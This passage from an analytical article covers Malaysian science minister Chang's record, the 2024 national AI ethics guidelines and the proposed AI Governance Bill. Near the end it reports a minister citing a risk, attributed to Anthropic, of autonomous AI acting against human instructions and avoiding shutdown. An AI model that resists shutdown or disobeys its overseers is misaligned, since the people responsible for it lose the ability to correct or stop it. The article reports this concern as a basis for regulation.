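Two other disputes involving Lynas are separate from the atomic energy licence. In June 2026 the Department of Environment, which does not answer to Chang, turned down the company's environmental impact assessment for an expansion at Gebeng. Morden's *DOE rejects Lynas EIA for Gebeng plant expansion* (2026) reported a rejection without a stated reason, while Lynas Rare Earths' *Malaysian EIA Process* (2026) described a request for an updated assessment and promised to submit one. Ghazali's *Parliament panel* (2026) reported that on 1 December a parliamentary committee urged a review of foreign investments because a deal between Lynas and the United States had raised concerns about military use.

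### The hydrogen roadmap

In 2023 Chang launched the Hydrogen Economy and Technology Roadmap, a plan to develop hydrogen as a fuel and an industry. It is meant to make Malaysia's energy supply more reliable, affordable and sustainable. Hydrogen gives off no carbon dioxide when it burns or powers a fuel cell, but most producers make it from natural gas, a process that releases carbon dioxide. Splitting water with renewable electricity avoids those emissions but usually costs more, so a clean hydrogen industry needs plenty of cheap renewable power.

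The obvious place in Malaysia for a hydrogen plant is Sarawak, a state on Borneo with large hydroelectric dams and its own power company. Sarawak opened a pilot hydrogen plant and refuelling station in its capital, Kuching, in 2019, so that project did not come from Chang's roadmap. MOSTI can pay for research and demonstrations, but large plants depend on the energy ministry, the Sarawak government and companies such as Petronas, the national oil company. Chang has no authority over any of them.

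### Research spending and the innovation ranking

In connection with Anwar's Ekonomi Madani economic programme, Chang said in August 2023 that Malaysia aimed to enter the top 20 of the Global Innovation Index by 2025 and to spend 3.5 per cent of its gross domestic product on research and development by 2030.

Malaysia missed the first target, a place in the top 20 of the Global Innovation Index. The World Intellectual Property Organization publishes the index every year. It combines measures of what countries put into innovation, such as education and research spending, with measures of what they produce, such as patents and high-technology exports. Malaysia ranked 36th in 2023, 33rd in 2024 and 34th in 2025, which was 14 places short of the target.

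The goal of spending 3.5 per cent of GDP on research is further off. Malaysia's share fell from 1.44 per cent in 2016 to 0.95 per cent in 2020, so it would have to nearly quadruple within ten years to meet the goal. That would put Malaysia roughly level with the United States and Japan.

MOSTI cannot close that gap from its own budget. In an economy of about RM2 trillion, 3.5 per cent of GDP is RM70 billion a year, and the ministry's budget is less than 2 per cent of that. Most of the money would have to come from companies, and the government can rarely order a company to spend more on research. It could do so through the Lynas licence, where doubling the rate brought in perhaps RM12 million a year.

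## The AI guidelines and the move towards an AI law, 2024 to 2026

### How MOSTI came to write the guidelines

In August 2022, four months before Chang became a minister, MOSTI launched a National AI Roadmap for 2021 to 2025 containing seven principles for responsible AI. One of its action plans was to write national guidelines on AI governance and ethics. Chang inherited that task, and MOSTI produced *The National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics*.

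The guidelines cite a survey from 2021 and 2022 as evidence that Malaysians did not trust AI. Of the roughly 800 respondents, 84 per cent disagreed that AI systems were secure, and the same share disagreed that users' privacy had proper safeguards. The respondents came from government, industry and associations in and around Kuala Lumpur, so the survey does not measure national opinion.

Chang described the project in a Facebook post on 10 October 2023, after a question in parliament about monitoring AI. Asia Business Outlook's *Malaysia to lay down guidelines for AI governance* reported that MOSTI was preparing a code of ethics with Universiti Teknologi Malaysia, other government agencies and industry. Chang said the code would be the foundation for regulating AI and would be ready in 2024, and that the government was considering whether the country needed an AI act.

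MOSTI expected to publish the AI guidelines in March 2024 but took six months longer. When they were nearly finished, Chang told reporters that they would not be legally binding but would set out for companies the "dos and don'ts" of using AI, according to TechNode Global.

Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof launched the guidelines in Putrajaya on 20 September 2024 (MOSTI, 2024). At the launch, Chang called them an initial reference for industry and said he hoped parliament would eventually turn parts of them into law, though this might take time. Until then, he said, companies should treat them as "a discipline to adhere to" (The Star, *AIGE to serve as initial reference for industries, AI players*, 2024).

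### What the guidelines contain

The seven principles largely follow earlier lists by UNESCO, the OECD and the European Commission:

- **Fairness:** AI systems should not discriminate against the people they serve.
- **Reliability, safety and control:** developers should test systems thoroughly, and humans must keep ultimate control of autonomous ones, above all where lives are at stake.
- **Privacy and security:** developers should obtain consent for the use of personal data where necessary and protect the data throughout the system's life.
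- **Inclusiveness:** everyone should benefit, including vulnerable groups.
- **Transparency:** people should be able to find out when AI contributes to a decision and how it works.
- **Accountability:** developers, owners and others involved must answer for a system's success or failure.
- **Pursuit of human benefit and happiness:** AI should improve people's lives, and humans should be able to oversee it and intervene.

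The guidelines also connect these principles to the Rukun Negara, the 1970 declaration of national values, and to Islamic teaching. If a principle conflicts with the federal constitution, the constitution prevails.

Most of the advice is in three parts, each for a different group. The first part is for end users, the people and organisations that use AI products. It advises them to protect their personal data, keep learning about AI and avoid depending on it too much. It also lists rights that consumers should have, such as the right to an explanation, to deal with a human instead of a machine, and to compensation for damage. Under the guidelines, developers and companies using AI should set up the systems that make these rights available.

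The second part is for policymakers, including regulators, industry associations and large companies that set rules for their suppliers. They should assign responsibility for each AI project, audit systems regularly and assess risks. As an example, the guidelines reproduce the European Union's scheme, which bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. The guidelines also propose a feasibility study for an independent advisory agency on AI.

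The most technical advice, in the third part, is for developers, designers and suppliers. They should check their data for bias, test models on data not used in training, monitor them after release, keep records and build in an emergency shut-off. Contractors who only build what a client orders should try to get responsible-AI clauses into their contracts. Four companies, including Petronas, explain how their products meet the seven principles, but these are their own accounts, not independent audits.

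The guidelines are voluntary. Existing laws, such as those on data protection and consumer rights, still apply to AI, and the guidelines list more than twenty that may be relevant. The list was not carefully compiled, since it includes the Adoption Act 1952, which is about adopting children.

The published text also contains passages that look like reviewers' comments. One recommends explaining each principle only once, because the explanations vary between sections. Another argues, reasonably, for limits on the responsibility of "B2B companies like Salesforce", an American software firm, for what their customers do with its tools. A company trying to follow the guidelines cannot easily tell which passages are official advice.

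### Transparency in practice

One of the ethical problems mentioned in the guidelines is a bank customer who wants to know why an algorithm refused a loan. Suppose a bank buys an AI system to screen loan applications. The transparency principle has five elements, which the bank could apply as follows:

1. Tell applicants that an AI system contributes to the decision.
2. State its purpose, such as estimating how likely a borrower is to default.
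3. Describe the training data, any historical or social bias in it, and how the developer checked its quality. If the data came from old loans and the bank used to lend less in some districts, it should disclose that.
4. Explain how it maintains and assesses the system.
5. Give applicants a way to challenge the decision.

The third step would probably be the hardest, because the supplier has most of the information. The guidelines therefore advise passing on details of where the data came from, how the developer trained and selected the model, and how it should behave.

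Even a bank willing to follow the guidelines would have to guess how much to do, because the transparency principle doesn't set a deadline for answering a challenge or specify how detailed the explanation must be. A short notice on a website might count as compliance. If the bank did nothing, a rejected applicant could not use the guidelines to force it to act and would have to show that it had broken a law. The Personal Data Protection Act might help, since it gives people access to the data a company holds about them, but that data would not necessarily show why the system turned them down.

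### The case for and against starting without a law

The main criticism of the guidelines is that nobody can enforce them. CyberPeace's *Malaysia's First AI Law Is Coming. Here's What's Actually in It* (2026) argues that Malaysia's earlier approach described responsible AI but "never made anyone legally responsible for anything". Sinar Project's *Leading Regional AI Governance* (2025), a civil society paper, called for an independent body to oversee AI safety, a public register of AI systems and a way to track complaints and remedies.

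The guidelines themselves support much of this criticism. They warn that without regulation the market might choose "the cheapest solutions, not the most ethical", and they list the lack of an AI law among the barriers to using AI in Malaysia. In his foreword, Fadillah wrote that policymakers must pass laws that protect consumers.

Chang started with guidance so that companies would have a reference while the government worked on legislation, which would take longer. The guidelines add that voluntary rules are easier to adapt as the technology changes and that each industry can fit them to its own needs.

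Waiting also made sense because MOSTI had not yet settled the operational definitions of its principles and planned to develop them later. A court could hardly fine a company for unfairness if the government had not decided what fairness required. But this justifies only a short delay, and voluntary guidance does little to show the government what a law should contain. Companies did not have to report which principles they followed or what went wrong. In May 2025 Chang said that industry had agreed to follow the guidelines, according to The Vibes' *AI Governance Guidelines set as interim regulatory reference* (2025), but the guidelines gave him no systematic way to check whether companies did.

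### The Digital Ministry takes the lead

While MOSTI was finishing the guidelines, responsibility for AI policy began to move to the Digital Ministry, which Anwar created under Gobind Singh Deo in a December 2023 cabinet reshuffle. The International Science Council (2025) gives the date as 2024, the ministry's first full year. At the launch of the guidelines, Gobind said they would play an important role once the National AI Office started work, as Twentytwo13's *New AI governance and ethics guidelines necessary to build cyber trust* reported. The office opened under his ministry in December 2024.

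The National AI Office coordinates AI policy across the government. On 1 July 2025 it began a public consultation on an AI action plan for 2026 to 2030 (Ministry of Digital, *NAIO Invites Public Input For National AI Action Plan*, 2025). MOSTI's roadmap ended in 2025, so national AI planning also passed to the Ministry of Digital.

The office also took on the preparatory work for an AI law. In The Sun Malaysia's *NAIO to submit AI law proposal to Gobind by month-end*, Gobind said the office would send him recommendations and he would then take a paper to the cabinet. Work on the bill would start only if the cabinet agreed.

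In May 2025, Chang still described the guidelines as the government's main tool. He said no specific law on AI misuse was planned at that stage and there was no clear timeline, but The Vibes quoted him as saying the "ultimate goal" was for the guidelines to "eventually be enforced as law". By November, Gobind, not Chang, controlled the content and timing of the planned law. Gobind said an AI Governance Bill was in the final phase of drafting, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill imminent* (2025). The bill was to cover harm from AI, incident reporting and ethical principles.

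MOSTI's remaining role is mainly in research and technology development. It can still support AI through its grants and Cradle Fund, and Chang's preface to the guidelines mentions MOSTI's work with the trade ministry on international technical standards. The guidelines also remain in use, and the National AI Office's *Practical Guide* builds on them to advise organisations that want to adopt AI. But Gobind told parliament in October 2026 that the Digital Ministry led on AI and brought the other ministries together.

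### The July 2026 proposals

On 10 July 2026 the National AI Office published a consultation paper on the AI Governance Bill and gave the public three weeks to respond. According to MLex's *Malaysia launches consultation on AI governance bill* (2026), the bill would be the country's first AI law covering every sector. Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), a Malaysian law firm, summarised the proposals.

The law would apply to developers, who shape what a system can do, and to deployers, such as the bank in the earlier example, who put it to use. It would cover companies established in Malaysia even if they used a system hosted abroad. Personal and household use would be exempt, as would systems used solely for national defence or security. The defence exemption is a step back from the guidelines in one respect, since they list military applications among those that need human control.

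A central AI authority would supervise risk assessments, investigate incidents and issue directions to reduce risks. It could delegate powers to "sectoral leads", existing institutions with expertise in a particular field. The authority would also train organisations and run sandboxes, where companies can test AI systems under controlled conditions.

Developers and deployers would have to show "due regard" for five principles: human dignity, transparency and explainability, clear accountability, safety and security, and responsible data governance. Showing due regard means applying the principles actively, in proportion to a system's context and likely effects. Fairness and inclusiveness, two of MOSTI's seven principles, are no longer separate principles. Data governance covers part of fairness, because good data makes a system fairer, but a system can still treat people unfairly when its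 data is accurate.

The heaviest duties would depend on the danger a system poses. The paper's basic list of harms consists of death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of a fundamental liberty and breaches of any written law. Officials would weigh how likely a harm is, how severe, how many people it affects, how long it lasts and whether anyone can undo it. They would then place the system in one of three tiers:

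- **Unacceptable risk:** someone developed or deployed the system with intent to cause harm.
- **High risk:** nobody intended harm, but the system creates a risk of it.
- **Low risk:** the system presents no foreseeable material harm.

A weakness of this scheme is its reliance on intent. The European rules reproduced in MOSTI's guidelines treat some practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, as unacceptable whatever the motive. Under the Malaysian proposal, a government agency that introduced social scoring in good faith would presumably fall into the second tier. The authority could still impose strict conditions, but a clear ban would be easier to enforce than a test of the agency's intent.

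The second tier is also very broad as worded. Many ordinary systems create some risk of injury or of breaking a law, so its reach will depend largely on the detailed rules for each sector. In *Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill* (2026), the consultancy Access Partnership expects high-risk uses to include clinical care, welfare decisions, employment and critical infrastructure, and warns that compliance could become onerous.

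Developers and deployers would have to report AI incidents, including near misses, and the public could complain to the authority. The reports would give the government information about failures, which it never got through voluntary guidance.

| | AI guidelines, 2024 | Proposed AI law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding, with stricter duties for higher risks |
| Main groups | End users, policymakers, developers and suppliers | Developers and deployers |
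| Principles | Seven | Five |
| Oversight | Feasibility study for an advisory agency | Central AI authority and sectoral leads |
| Incidents | Companies encouraged to monitor and report | Compulsory reporting and official investigations |

The most important change for the rejected loan applicant would be that someone could investigate the bank. The bill might not give the applicant everything in MOSTI's five steps, because transparency would be proportionate to the risk and context. It is also uncertain whether an unexplained refusal would count as a harm under the proposed framework if the bank had broken no law and infringed no constitutional liberty.

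Deputy Digital Minister Wilson Ugak Kumbong has since told parliament that the AI bill would also create a legal duty of care for those who develop and implement AI, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia's AI bill to introduce statutory duty of care for developers* (2026). The Digital Ministry said the bill would require regular risk assessments and filters against harmful content for chatbots aimed at children, according to The Star's *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry* (2026).

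### Where the bill stands

The bill had still not been introduced in parliament by early December 2026, a year after Gobind said its drafting was nearly complete. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Regional Round-Up* (2026) had expected the cabinet to consider the issues in June 2026, and when the consultation opened in July, the government still hoped to introduce the bill that year. In September, Gobind said it might be delayed until the first quarter of 2027, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026). By 5 October, the expected date was early 2027 (The Star's *Gobind* (2026)).

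On 24 November Gobind was still telling parliament what the bill would do. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) reported that the government was also developing an AI safety institute to test systems and devise safety standards. The institute would be part of AI Malaysia, which Gobind says will provide specialised knowledge of the technology's risks.

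The timetable leaves little room for another delay. If Anwar calls the general election around the end of August 2027, as he has suggested, a bill introduced in March would have less than six months to pass both houses. If parliament dissolved before the bill passed, it would lapse, and the next government would have to decide whether to start again. Until a law takes effect, MOSTI's voluntary guidelines and existing legislation remain the main general rules for AI in Malaysia.

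### Chang's own views on AI

In 2025 and 2026 Chang argued that Malaysia must develop AI responsibly and not only adopt systems from elsewhere. He has also argued for data centres and skilled workers. These are sensible priorities for a country that wants its own AI industry, and MOSTI's guidelines list weak computing infrastructure and a shortage of AI specialists as two of the main obstacles. But a data centre in Malaysia does not by itself give the country control over AI, because a foreign company can own it and run foreign models there.

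Chang's few known remarks on the risks of AI mostly concern familiar harms. At the 2024 launch he mentioned bias, violations of privacy and the loss of jobs, according to Malaysiakini's *Launch of AIGE Guidelines* (2024). His comments on regulation in May 2025 came amid growing concern about scams that use AI. He has consistently wanted an eventual AI law, but has said little in public about what it should prohibit or how the state should punish violations.

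His preface to the guidelines is similarly general. He hoped they would build trust and reduce ethical risks while speeding up AI adoption and making the country more competitive. He did not discuss what the government should do if those aims conflict, for example if a safety test would delay a profitable product.

The guidelines discuss catastrophic risk in more detail than Chang has, and their treatment is sceptical. A section headed "Alleged Catastrophic Dangers" warns against inventing "imaginary dangers" and against assuming without evidence that machines will turn hostile. However, another page quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that AI could end the human race, and the guidelines don't reconcile the two. The sceptical passage is the ministry's text, and Chang is not known to have repeated it.

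Gobind has since taken a different position. In October 2026 he told parliament that the government recognised the risk, reported by the American AI company Anthropic, of autonomous AI acting against human instructions and avoiding shutdown. Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* quotes him as saying that this called for stronger AI ethics and safety. A system can resist being switched off without being hostile, so the guidelines' argument against hostile machines does not answer this concern.

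Both ministers have also spoken about AI education. In August 2026 Chang said there was not yet a specific AI programme for younger children. The guidelines had promoted an online course called AI untuk Rakyat ("AI for the People"), but it was for students, professionals and older people. In October, when an MP raised the need to teach schoolchildren about AI risks, Gobind said his ministry was ready to work with others on lessons for primary and secondary schools.
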